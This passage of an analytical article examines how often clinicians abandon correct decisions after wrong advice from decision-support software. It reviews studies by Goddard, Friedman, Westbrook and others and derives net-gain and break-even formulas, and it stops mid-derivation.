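# When clinicians abandon a correct decision after wrong computer advice: effects on accuracy and on the net benefit of decision support

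## What a negative switch is

A negative switch occurs when a clinician abandons a correct decision for a wrong one after software gives wrong advice, such as a mistaken drug warning or diagnosis. The same software also leads clinicians to change wrong decisions to correct ones, so negative switches alone do not show whether patients are better off with it.

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) includes a useful example, a case written for an experiment with 26 general practitioners. A 28-year-old woman has oval red patches across her chest, back and limbs, and has had headaches, fever and aches for a week. She has been camping, where insects bit her many times. The working diagnosis is Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks carry. She is five months pregnant, which is mentioned in the last line of the notes. The right prescription is amoxicillin, and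 suppose the doctor writes that. The software then recommends doxycycline, a standard treatment for Lyme disease in other adults but unsuitable in pregnancy. The doctor remembers that doxycycline is the usual choice and changes the prescription. This change from a correct decision to a wrong one after incorrect advice is a negative switch.

### Decision-support tools

A decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. Much of the literature calls it a clinical decision support system, or CDSS. Goddard cites a narrower definition, under which the software must use at least two items of the patient's data. That definition excludes an electronic drug reference that a doctor only uses to look things up.

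Researchers built the first decision support tools in the 1970s. Most current tools still run on rules, according to a 2025 review, *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. Experts write these rules from guidelines and their own judgement. For example, a rule may trigger a warning when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated prescribing system like those in hospitals. When a prescriber enters a drug that triggers an alert, a box shows a general warning, followed by the details. The prescriber must either remove the drug or override the alert and give a reason.

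Developers build image-reading AI by adjusting a neural network until its output matches the labels radiologists have already given to thousands of images, rather than by writing rules by hand. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, trained a network this way on more than 13,000 X-ray examinations of the shoulder, arm and hand. For each new examination, the network outputs a diagnosis (pathology or no pathology), a confidence percentage, and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the result. It had done well on laboratory test images, but its diagnosis was correct for only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the experiment.

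Large language models are the newest kind of decision support. They take in free text, such as a doctor's notes, and produce free text in return, which *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) identifies as the difference from rule-based systems. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one such system at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. A button in the patient record sends the notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the version studied, the model returns several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, missing tests and treatment, which the clinician is free to ignore. Over three months in 2024, clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

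AI use is now widespread in richer countries too. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of physicians reported using AI in their work, double the share in 2023, though much of that use is for paperwork and summaries. A French-language blog post, *OpenEvidence* (2026), describes a JAMA analysis of the question-answering service of the same name. More than 950,000 American clinicians asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions were about treatment and 14% were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% were outside the doctor's own field, where doctors are least likely to notice a wrong answer.

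### Four outcomes

To find a negative switch, a researcher has to know what the clinician would have done without the advice. Usually, the clinician makes a pre-advice decision, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. The researcher marks both decisions as right or wrong against an agreed standard, which gives four possible outcomes for each case.

| Pre-advice decision | Final decision | Outcome |
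|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The clinician keeps a correct decision |
| Right | Wrong | Negative switch |
| Wrong | Right | Positive switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error remains |

In older papers, and in Goddard's thesis, the term for a negative switch is "negative consultation".

The rows show whether the answer was right, not whether it stayed the same. Another of Goddard's patients is a 65-year-old man with asthma and a painful, swollen knee. Paracetamol and codeine count as right for him, while diclofenac and naproxen count as wrong because drugs of that type can worsen asthma. A doctor who changes the prescription from paracetamol to codeine therefore belongs in the first row, and one who changes it from diclofenac to naproxen belongs in the last.

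Marking answers only as right or wrong also hides how much worse the new decision is. Goddard points out that real prescriptions range from the gold standard to the fatally dangerous. The definition also does not require the advice to have been wrong. A clinician can abandon a correct decision after misreading good advice, or because of second thoughts unrelated to it. Most negative switches presumably follow wrong advice, but their total may differ from the number of cases in which the tool misled someone.

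Net gain is the number of positive switches minus the number of negative switches, as a share of all cases. It equals the change in accuracy, and the table makes it easy to see why. Before the advice, the correct decisions are those in the first two rows (right-right and right-wrong). Afterwards they are those in the first and third (right-right and wrong-right). The right-right cases appear in both totals and cancel, so that

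net gain = accuracy after advice − accuracy before advice = (positive switches − negative switches) ÷ all cases.

Switches are seldom this easy to count in routine care. In Kenya, physicians who reviewed 1,469 of the consultations for Agweyu and colleagues found harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of those, the clinician's final notes contained some or all of the harmful advice. In 118 consultations, the tool's advice mitigated a risk in the clinician's first notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad recommendations. The 67 and 118 consultations resemble negative and positive switches, but the categories are looser because the reviewers checked whether harmful advice had entered the notes, and the first version of those notes may already have had faults.

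### Automation bias and other causes

Many researchers explain negative switches by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea came from aviation research, which also distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the tool did not flag it.

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe from a list of drugs for each of nine invented patients. Every list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three of the nine, the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised an alert about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference in the system. When the software was wrong,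 students missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% without software, and left out the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% without software. When the alerts were correct, students missed the dangerous drug in only 8% of scenarios.

These error rates do not measure switches, because Lyell and colleagues did not ask the students for a judgement on each drug before any alert could appear. Commission and omission describe how the tool's output relates to the mistake, whereas a negative switch depends on what the clinician had decided beforehand. The doctor who gives up amoxicillin for doxycycline makes both an error of commission and a negative switch. A colleague who did not know what to prescribe and followed the same advice would make only the error of commission. An error of omission can also involve a switch, as when a radiologist notices a faint shadow on a scan, sees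 that the software has not marked it, and decides that it is nothing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, suggests that a missing prompt may matter as much as an incorrect one.

Researchers can observe a negative switch, whereas automation bias is a claim about why it happened. Goddard uses changes from right to wrong to measure automation bias, which is convenient but probably attributes too many of those changes to the bias. Rainey and colleagues separate the two ideas, using "decision switching" for any change of mind, for better or worse, whether it comes from new information or from reconsidering the old.

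Doubt is one alternative explanation to automation bias. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment were less confident, on average, in the prescriptions they went on to change. That comparison covers every change, good or bad, so it is only indirect evidence about negative switches. An unsure doctor who follows advice is not necessarily careless. Suppose a doctor is right in 60 of 100 cases and a tool is right in 80, each case has only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 44 cases, with the doctor right in 12 and the tool right in 32. If the doctor cannot tell the 12 from the 32, the best policy is to follow the tool every time. That policy produces 32 positive switches and 12 negative ones, and an observer who saw only the 12 might well attribute them to automation bias.

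Another possible explanation is trust in advisers generally. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so at least some apparent deference to machines may be deference to anyone who seems knowledgeable. It is also unclear whether distrust prevents negative switches, since two of the four general practitioners in Goddard's study who called the tool unreliable still made them.

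Even when the computer's advice does seem to have caused the switch, a failure to check it may not fully explain what happened. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors studies in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing".

Some negative switches also happen by chance. A doctor torn between two drugs may choose one at first and the other when asked again, even with no advice in between. This background switching goes in both directions and adds to the count of negative switches in any study where doctors answer twice. Goddard had no group of doctors who answered twice without advice, so we cannot tell from the thesis how many of its switches would have happened anyway.

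### Two tools with the same net gain

Positive and negative switches offset each other, so very different tools can have the same net figure. In the invented example below, clinicians try each of two tools on 100 cases, of which they get 60 right on their own.

| Per 100 cases | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 59 | 40 |
| Negative switches | 1 | 20 |
| Positive switches | 6 | 25 |
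| Wrong before and after | 34 | 15 |
| Correct before advice | 60 | 60 |
| Correct after advice | 65 | 65 |

Both tools have a net gain of 5 points, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy with and without the tool.

The two tools affect patients very differently. Tool A changes the quality of the decision for 7 of the 100 patients, improving it for 6 and worsening it for 1. Tool B changes it for 45, improving it for 25 and worsening it for 20. Those 20 patients had a clinician who was already right, and they would have been better off without the software. Clinicians using tool A abandoned 1 of their 60 correct decisions, while those using tool B abandoned a third of theirs.

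Whether tool B's 25 corrections justify its 20 losses depends on how serious the errors were. The corrections might mostly replace an adequate painkiller with a slightly better one, while the losses include cases like prescribing doxycycline in pregnancy. Accuracy would then rise by 5 points, but patients would probably be worse off overall. The corrections could equally involve the more serious errors, and the net gain would still be 5 points.

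Preventing negative switches would also help tool B more than tool A. Halving tool B's negative switches without losing any corrections would raise its net gain from 5 points to 15. The same change would raise tool A's net gain by half a point.

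## The first studies to count switches

Researchers can tell tool A from tool B only if they report both kinds of switch. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) reported both in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, which studied two diagnostic programs of the 1990s, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Later researchers used the same before-and-after method and still compare their rates with those from 1999.

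### Two diagnostic programs

The experiment ran from 1995 to 1998 at three American university medical centres, none of which had helped to develop either program. Each centre supplied 72 participants: 24 faculty physicians, 24 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 24 final-year medical students. The researchers lost the data of one of the 216 participants.

ILIAD and QMR both produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses from the symptoms and test results the user entered. ILIAD covered 920 diseases and estimated the probability of each diagnosis. QMR covered 623 diseases and rated the links between findings and diseases on five-point scales.

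The researchers prepared 36 difficult cases from real patients, and each participant worked through nine of them after some training. For each case the participant listed possible diagnoses in order, consulted the program and then made a new list. Friedman and colleagues counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on it, so a doctor who moved the right diagnosis from first place to fourth was still counted as correct. A negative switch meant that the right diagnosis had dropped off the list, which is less serious than writing the wrong prescription.

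The 215 remaining participants produced 1,935 pairs of lists. The right diagnosis was on 764 of the first lists (39.5%) and 879 of the second (45.4%). Participants made 232 positive switches (12.0% of cases) and 117 negative ones (6.0%), losing about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. The net gain was 115 cases (5.9%). In almost half the cases, the right diagnosis was on neither list.

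Those totals combine groups that did not benefit equally. Students gained more than residents and faculty. Scores for the quality of the whole list also rose more for QMR users (0.45 standard deviations) than for ILIAD users (0.20).

The cause of the 117 losses is less clear. Participants entered the findings themselves, so two people with the same patient could see different suggestions, and the published rates do not show how often the suggestions were wrong. No group reconsidered the cases without a program, so some of the losses may have come from reconsidering the case rather than from the program's advice.

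Later accounts are often more definite than this. Goddard describes the 6% as cases in which wrong computer advice made doctors abandon a correct decision. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a 2023 paper on software for planning cancer treatment, interprets a 6% figure the same way, and that figure almost certainly comes from this experiment. The passage does not mention the 12% of cases in which doctors switched from a wrong decision to a correct one.

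### Searches for information

The next few counts of switches came from studies of online searching, in which clinicians answered a medical question, searched for evidence on a computer and answered again. The software gave no advice about a particular patient. Clinicians chose what to type, which documents to open and how to apply what they read, so a switch to a wrong answer could result from a poor search term or a misread article. These systems fall outside the usual definition of a decision-support tool, but later papers often list the switch rates from these studies alongside Friedman's.

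The studies overlap partly because their researchers were connected. Charles Friedman co-authored both of the early search studies led by William Hersh, published in 2000 and 2002, and later sat on the doctoral committee of Ann McKibbon, who ran another. Participants in both of Hersh's studies searched MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals. Although much the same team ran both, 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong in one study and 10.5% in the other, according to *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (McKibbon, 2013).

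Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005), in *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, recruited 75 clinicians in Australia: 26 hospital doctors, 18 family practitioners and 31 senior nurses. According to a later paper on the same experiment, *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, participants worked in a university computer laboratory and had 80 minutes to answer eight questions, with instructions to spend no more than ten minutes on any one. One question was whether the evidence supports putting drainage tubes in the ears of a child whose hearing is normal, and the correct answer was no.

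Westbrook and colleagues report that searching raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 50%. Nurses started well behind doctors, with 17% correct, but had caught up by the end. After searching, 33% of answers went from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, while 40% were wrong both times.

These percentages are slightly inconsistent, since 29 plus 33 minus 7 is 55, not 50. This is probably because the accuracy figures cover all 600 answers and the switches cover a smaller set. McKibbon and Goddard both give 557 as the number of answers in this study. The net gain is 21 percentage points by the accuracy figures or 26 by the switches.

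McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) found much less benefit. Preddie (2008) reviewed their study in *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy*. In the study, 23 primary care physicians in Canada and the United States each looked up two questions using any electronic sources they chose, spending an average of 13 minutes on the pair. They had 18 of the 46 answers right before searching and 19 afterwards. Six answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

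The 11% rate that later papers quote for this study comes from five of 46 answers. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 23%. Goddard's thesis makes the rate look much more precise than it is, because it describes the study as 26 participants with 46 cases each, which would be nearly 1,200 answers.

The participants were also unusual. Most were volunteers with a strong interest in evidence-based medicine. McKibbon (2005) selected physicians with high or low scores on scales of attitude to risk for *The Effect of Risk Attitude and Uncertainty Comfort*, a dissertation that appears to report the same experiment. The participants also chose their own two questions from a set of 23. If they picked questions they felt unsure about, their answers would have been easier to shift in both directions.

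McKibbon and Fridsma suggested that the five losses may have come from poor choice of source, weak searching, lack of time or automation bias. The search studies can't distinguish between these causes, but they show that clinicians sometimes give up correct answers when no software has recommended a different one.

### Goddard's prescribing experiment

In all of this work, researchers wanted to know whether a system helped, and they reported negative switches as a secondary result. Goddard set out to count negative switches. She needed to control how often the advice was wrong, so she built a simulated prescribing tool instead of testing a real one. Her 2012 thesis reports the results, and a journal paper followed in 2014.

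Each of the 26 general practitioners saw 20 invented patients in random order, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard. The tool gave correct advice for 14 patients and incorrect advice for six, three from each difficulty level. The computer chose those six at random for each doctor, so the same patient could come with incorrect advice for one doctor and correct advice for another. This separated the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case, which Friedman's design could not do.

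One of the patients is a 23-year-old man who banged his elbow six weeks ago and now has a swollen, infected joint and a mild fever. The doctor could assume the diagnosis was correct and only had to type a prescription and rate their confidence in it. The tool then recommended either flucloxacillin, an antibiotic that treats the infection, or a drug such as ibuprofen, which would only ease the pain and swelling. The doctor could then keep the prescription or type a new one. The information page had warned that some of the answers might be incorrect.

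Goddard did not let doctors go back to the patient's notes once they had seen the advice, because a second reading might have improved their answers and she wanted to measure only the effect of the advice. This probably also made bad advice harder to reject, since a doctor who had forgotten, for example, that the woman with Lyme disease was pregnant could not check.

Goddard needed cases with an agreed right answer, so she adapted 35 from anonymised ones on the internet. Two general practitioners and a pharmacist rated their difficulty and suggested the best prescription for each. She kept the 20 on which they agreed most, and two more general practitioners checked those. Six people piloted the whole experiment, and one of them reported changing an antidepressant from fluoxetine to duloxetine on the tool's incorrect advice, with "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

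The 26 doctors made 520 pairs of decisions:

| Pre-advice decision | Final decision | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

Accuracy rose from 50.4% (262 cases) to 58.3% (303 cases), a net gain of 41 cases, or 7.9 percentage points. Clinicians corrected about five wrong decisions for every two correct ones they abandoned. The tool was wrong 30% of the time, and this ratio was slightly better than in Friedman's experiment.

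Negative switches were spread fairly widely, with 15 of the 26 doctors making at least one. Those 15 made 27 negative switches, an average of 1.8 each. Twenty-four of the 26 doctors changed at least one prescription. The doctors made 117 changes in all, of which 22 replaced one right answer with another or one wrong answer with another.

#### Who took part

Goddard calculated that she needed 72 participants. Her first invitations, sent through professional contacts, recruited one participant. A mailing company then emailed 3,005 general practitioners, of whom 119 opened the message and 23 followed the link. A few more people came through colleagues. Thirty-four people registered and 26 finished, despite the offer of a prize draw. She reports a response rate below 5%, and the rate for the mailing alone was below 1%.

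She had planned to make half of the doctors work under time pressure, but had to drop that comparison. The low response also makes it unclear whom the 26 doctors represent. The proportions of men and women were similar to those among British general practitioners, and the volunteers were perhaps a little younger, but doctors who volunteer to test prescribing software may like it more than most doctors do. That could have made them more willing to accept its advice, or better at spotting its mistakes.

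#### The simulated tool

No patient could come to harm in this experiment, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would with real patients. They had also never seen the tool before, and Goddard suggests that they may have trusted it less than a real one, which would make negative switches rarer. But they had to treat 20 different conditions in about half an hour without the notes, which probably made them more inclined to accept the advice. I don't expect these influences to cancel out exactly.

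#### Counting the same doctors twenty times

The 520 decisions are not independent, because each doctor made 20 of them and every doctor saw the same 20 patients. Some doctors changed their minds far more often than others, and those doctors tended to make more negative switches. Treating the decisions as independent gives the 5.2% rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 7.4%, which understates the uncertainty.

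Goddard recognised the problem and repeated her main tests with the doctor as the unit of analysis. Doctors were still more likely to switch to a wrong prescription after wrong advice, and to a correct one after right advice. This supports the claim that the advice influenced the doctors, but it does not make 5.2% a reliable estimate for general practitioners as a whole.

#### Marking the answers

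Doctors typed their prescriptions as free text, so Goddard had to judge which were correct, and some of these judgments depended on what the doctor did after seeing the advice. When a doctor first named the correct drug but gave no dose, Goddard marked that answer wrong if the doctor then added the correct dose, which produced a positive switch. She marked it right if the doctor followed advice to give an incorrect dose, which produced a negative switch. She also marked it right if the doctor changed nothing.

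She used this rule to capture the direction of each change, but it meant that identical first answers could receive different marks, and it turned ambiguous cases into switches of both kinds. The thesis does not report how many of the 95 switches arose this way.

Three other experts checked a random sample of 20 first answers, and the crude agreement between raters was 85%. That is respectable for prescribing, where doctors often disagree about the best drug, but 15% disagreement is high when the outcome of interest occurs in about 5% of cases.

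### The range of 6% to 11%

Before running the experiment, Goddard had reviewed earlier research on automation bias in medicine and other fields, and a version of the review appeared in a journal in 2012. She found four healthcare studies that reported negative switches. The rate was 6% in Friedman's study, 7% in Westbrook's, 11% in McKibbon and Fridsma's, and 8% (21 of 272 cases) in a study by Berner and colleagues (2003). The statement that clinicians abandon a correct decision in 6% to 11% of cases comes from these four studies.

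The review treats the four studies as similar in design because in each, clinicians chose whether to consult the text and received no alerts. But two of them were the search studies by Westbrook and by McKibbon and Fridsma. The range excludes Hersh's studies, whose lower figure would have widened it to 4.5–11%.

Goddard concluded that automation bias was a real and fairly common effect that researchers had seldom studied deliberately. She did not average the four rates, because none of the studies had a control group for this outcome. She did combine the results of a different set of four experiments, in which some clinicians received wrong computer output and others worked without it. Three involved reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and one tested whether nurses noticed errors in drug infusions.

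Clinicians made the corresponding error in 54% of cases with the wrong output and 42% without it. Pooling the data, she estimated that wrong output raised the risk of error by 26% (confidence interval 11% to 44%). This is better evidence that bad advice causes mistakes, because it includes a comparison with cases without the wrong output. But like the error rates of Lyell and colleagues, it does not measure negative switches.

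The four switch rates would not be comparable even with a control group, because each is a share of all cases, and clinicians can abandon a correct decision only in cases where their first decision was correct. The table shows how much this matters for the studies that report enough detail.

| Study | Task | Right at first | Negative switches, share of all cases | Share of right answers abandoned |
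|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Listing diagnoses | 39.5% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Searching for evidence | 29% | 7% | About 25% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | Searching for evidence | 39% | 10.9% | 28% |
| Goddard | Prescribing | 50.4% | 5.2% | 10% |

Friedman's participants gave up about one in seven of their correct diagnoses, while Westbrook's gave up about one in four of their correct answers. The rates across all cases were closer, at 6% and 7%, because a smaller share of Westbrook's initial answers were correct.

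How often the advice is wrong matters just as much. Goddard made the tool wrong 30% of the time, which partly explains her rate of 5.2%. If she had chosen 10%, and the doctors had responded to bad advice in the same way, the rate would have been nearer 2%. The earlier studies do not report how often their systems were wrong, and for a search engine it is unclear what that figure would mean. Goddard suggests that her rate may have been lower than the others because her doctors worked without interruption on familiar kinds of problem, with several acceptable drugs to choose from. These explanations are all possible, but she also calls the comparison tenuous, and the systems may simply have been wrong at different rates.

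The tasks also differed in the form of answer they required. On a yes-or-no question, every change of mind turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. A doctor revising a list of possible diagnoses can add the computer's suggestion and keep the right diagnosis, and one writing a prescription can switch from one acceptable drug to another. An average of the four rates would therefore depend mostly on which tasks the researchers chose, and it would not predict how often clinicians using another tool will abandon a correct decision.

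## How gains and losses add up

Goddard's 5.2% depends on how often doctors received wrong advice after choosing a correct prescription, and how readily they then gave that prescription up. Separating the two gives a rough idea of what would happen with better advice or better doctors.

### The net-gain formula

Cases fall into four groups, depending on whether the clinician was right before seeing the advice and whether the advice was right. Suppose for now that clinicians never give up a correct decision when the advice is also correct, and never find the right answer when both they and the advice were wrong. Then all the positive switches come from cases where the clinician was wrong and the advice was right, and all the negative switches come from cases where the clinician was right and the advice was wrong.

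The correction rate is the share of cases with a wrong clinician and right advice in which the clinician changes to the right decision. The loss rate is the share of cases with a right clinician and wrong advice in which the clinician changes to a wrong decision. Writing P for a share of all cases,

net gain = P(clinician wrong, advice right) × correction rate − P(clinician right, advice wrong) × loss rate.

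*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, on skin cancer and bowel lesions, and the others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos. On average, the person was wrong and the AI right in 21% of cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where only the AI was right, and in 20% of the cases where only they were right. The net gain in accuracy is therefore 0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20, or about 4.5 percentage points.

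That figure is rough. Berger and colleagues also estimated accuracy with and without advice directly, and those estimates imply a gain closer to 3 points. Multiplying averages taken over ten datasets gives only an approximate result, and the same people judged the same cases with and without advice in only five of the ten.

Computer scientists often use other names for these rates. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) defined "relative AI reliance", which is the correction rate, and "relative self-reliance", which is one minus the loss rate. A relative self-reliance of 80% therefore means a loss rate of 20%. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, and *To Err Is AI!* (2024) writes them as ratios of counts.

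*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same gain in accuracy can come from taking correct advice more often or from better distinguishing good advice from bad. With the averages from Berger and colleagues, the formula gives a gain of 2.1 points in accuracy for raising the correction rate by ten points, and 1.3 for cutting the loss rate by ten points.

### Which cases to divide by

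Goddard's 27 negative switches produce very different percentages depending on the denominator.

| Denominator | Cases | Negative switches as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 520 | 5.2% |
| First decision right | 262 | 10.3% |
| Advice wrong | 156 | 17.3% |
| Switches between right and wrong, either way | 95 | 28.4% |
| First decision right and advice wrong | About 79 | About 34% |

Only the last row is the loss rate. Goddard describes the 17.3% as the share of incorrect advice that doctors followed, but in about half of the 156 cases of incorrect advice, the doctor was already wrong and had no correct decision to abandon. The figure also excludes any doctor who switched from one wrong drug to the wrong drug the tool recommended.

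The thesis does not report how often a doctor was right and the advice wrong, so the 79 is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the 262 correct first decisions by the 30% of advice that was wrong. This assumes that the tool's errors were unrelated to the doctors' errors. Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, so any link between the two would be due to chance, though the assumption would be doubtful in most studies. The true number could plausibly be about ten higher or lower by chance, which would put the loss rate between 30% and 40%.

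By the same reasoning, of the 258 cases the doctors first got wrong, 70%, or about 181, would have come with correct advice. The doctors made 68 positive switches, a correction rate of 38%. They missed the other 113 or so corrections, about four for every negative switch.

Both rates are calculated on the assumption that every negative switch followed wrong advice and every positive switch followed right advice. Background switching probably accounts for a few of these switches, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

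The choice of denominator also affects how to read one of Goddard's statistical tests. Of the 95 switches between right and wrong answers, 28% were from right to wrong. She compared this with the 30% of advice that was wrong, found no significant difference, and concluded that doctors had done no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. But 30% is a suitable benchmark only because these doctors were right about half the time before seeing the advice. If they had been right 90% of the time and had followed good and bad advice equally readily, 79% of the switches would have been from right to wrong.

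The choice of denominator matters in other experiments too. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses. In one series of cases, 34 participants accepted wrong recommendations 185 times, which was 49% of the wrong recommendations and 26% of all recommendations. The second figure is so high because more than half of the recommendations were wrong. Some of the acceptances may not have been switches from a correct decision, since participants may already have favoured the wrong option.

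In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They exclude agreements because these don't show whose judgement the person followed. Disagreements are a better denominator than all cases, but the measure still combines corrections with losses. For the averages from Berger and colleagues, it is about 29%, a weighted average of the 34% correction rate and the 20% loss rate.

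### Break-even advice accuracy

Let *h* be the clinician's accuracy alone, *a* the accuracy of the advice, *c* the correction rate and *l* the loss rate. If the clinician and the tool make errors independently, the clinician is wrong and the advice right in (1 − *h*)*a* of cases, and the clinician is right and the advice wrong in *h*(1 − *a*). So

net gain = (1 − *h*)*ac* − *h*(1 − *a*)*l*.

The tool breaks even when the two terms are equal:

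(1 − *h*)*ac* = *h*(1 − *a*)*l*

*a* × [*hl* + (1 − *h*)*c*] = *hl*

break-even advice accuracy = *hl* ÷ [*hl* + (1 − *h*)*c*].

For the doctors in Goddard's study, *h* is 0.504, *l* is about 0.34 and *c* is about 0.38, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 48%. The tool they used was right 70% of the time, well above break-even.

More accurate doctors would need a much better tool. The table keeps Goddard's correction and loss rates and changes only the doctors' own accuracy.

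| Doctor's accuracy alone | Break-even advice accuracy | Net gain, advice 70% accurate | Net gain, advice 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | +8.0 points | +15.2 points |
| 60% | 58% | +4.4 | +11.5 |
| 70% | 68% | +0.7 | +7.8 |
| 80% | 78% | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| 90% | 89% | −6.6 | +0.3 |

The advice raised accuracy by almost 8 points in the experiment, but the same advice would lower accuracy by 6.6 points for doctors who were right 90% of the time without it. Per 100 cases, these doctors would abandon about nine correct decisions and correct fewer than three wrong ones, because they would start with 90 correct decisions and only 10 wrong ones.

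It is unlikely that such doctors would really change their minds as often as Goddard's did. Someone who is usually right may well be more confident, and her doctors were less confident in the prescriptions they changed. But lower switching rates would not necessarily rescue the tool. The formula is easier to interpret in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

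break-even odds for the advice = clinician's odds × (*l* ÷ *c*).

For doctors of a given accuracy, the break-even accuracy of the advice depends only on the ratio of the correction rate to the loss rate. If the doctors who are 90% accurate switched half as often after both good and bad advice, they would lose 3.3 points instead of 6.6, but the break-even accuracy would still be 89%. To break even with advice that is 70% accurate, they would need a correction rate almost four times their loss rate. In Berger and colleagues' data, the correction rate was 1.7 times the loss rate.

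*Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* shows the effect of the clinician's starting accuracy. In the study, 26 testers each diagnosed eight cases before and after using diagnostic software. Before using it, they got 34 of 52 answers wrong on the two hard cases and 24 of 156 wrong on the six easier ones.

| | Two hard cases | Six easier cases |
|---|---|---|
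| First answers right | 18 of 52 (35%) | 132 of 156 (85%) |
| Errors corrected | 18 of 34 (53%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Right answers lost | 1 of 18 (6%) | 6 of 132 (5%) |
| Net gain | 33 points | 6 points |

The share of errors that the testers corrected was similar in both groups, as was the share of right answers they lost. The net gain was still more than five times as large in the hard cases, because there were more errors to correct. The numbers are small, and the shares are not true correction and loss rates because they do not account for whether the software's suggestion was right. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reports a related pattern in mammography, where computer prompts helped weaker readers and hindered the best ones.

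### Equal correction and loss rates

If clinicians are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice when it contradicts them, *c* equals *l* and the break-even formula reduces to *a* = *h*. The tool must be more accurate than the clinician. The net gain becomes

net gain = *c* × (*a* − *h*).

The doctors in Goddard's study had similar estimated loss and correction rates, at 34% and 38%, and there were too few switches to show that the underlying rates differed. When the two rates are equal, clinicians using the tool end up with an accuracy between their own and the tool's.

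Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, find a similar limit for a different arrangement, in which a person sees the advice before choosing between two possible answers. If the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, the final accuracy is never higher than the AI's and can be much lower. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time and the person accepts 70% of its advice at random, the final accuracy is 58%, because overriding correct advice on a two-answer question always produces an error.

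A tool that is more accurate than its user can still do harm if considering its advice takes up time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which a user working alone is right 60% of the time and an aid is right 70% of the time. After considering the advice, the user either accepts it or solves the problem in the time remaining. The user's accuracy in that remaining time is 40%, so if the user accepts half the advice, overall accuracy falls to 55%. The equal-rates rule fails here because the formula treats *h* as fixed, but consulting the aid makes the user's own judgement worse.

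### When clinician and tool fail on the same cases

A blurred X-ray or an unusual presentation can mislead both the clinician and the tool. They then make errors on the same cases more often than they would by chance, and they disagree less often. The table extends the earlier example of a doctor who is right in 60 of 100 cases and a tool that is right in 80.

| Per 100 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
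|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 56 |
| Clinician wrong, tool right | 32 | 24 |
| Clinician right, tool wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Net gain if *c* = 40%, *l* = 40% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Net gain if *c* = 50%, *l* = 20% | 13.6 | 11.2 |

When the tool and the clinician make errors on the same cases, there are eight fewer cases where advice could correct a mistake and eight fewer where it could overturn a right answer. If the clinician follows good and bad advice equally often, these changes cancel, and the tool must still be more accurate than the clinician to produce a net gain, however much their errors overlap.

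If the clinician is better at taking good advice than bad, shared errors reduce the gain, because the lost corrections would have outnumbered the avoided losses. In general, if the two are wrong together in an extra share *d* of cases, beyond what independence predicts, the net gain falls by *d* × (*c* − *l*). The break-even accuracy becomes

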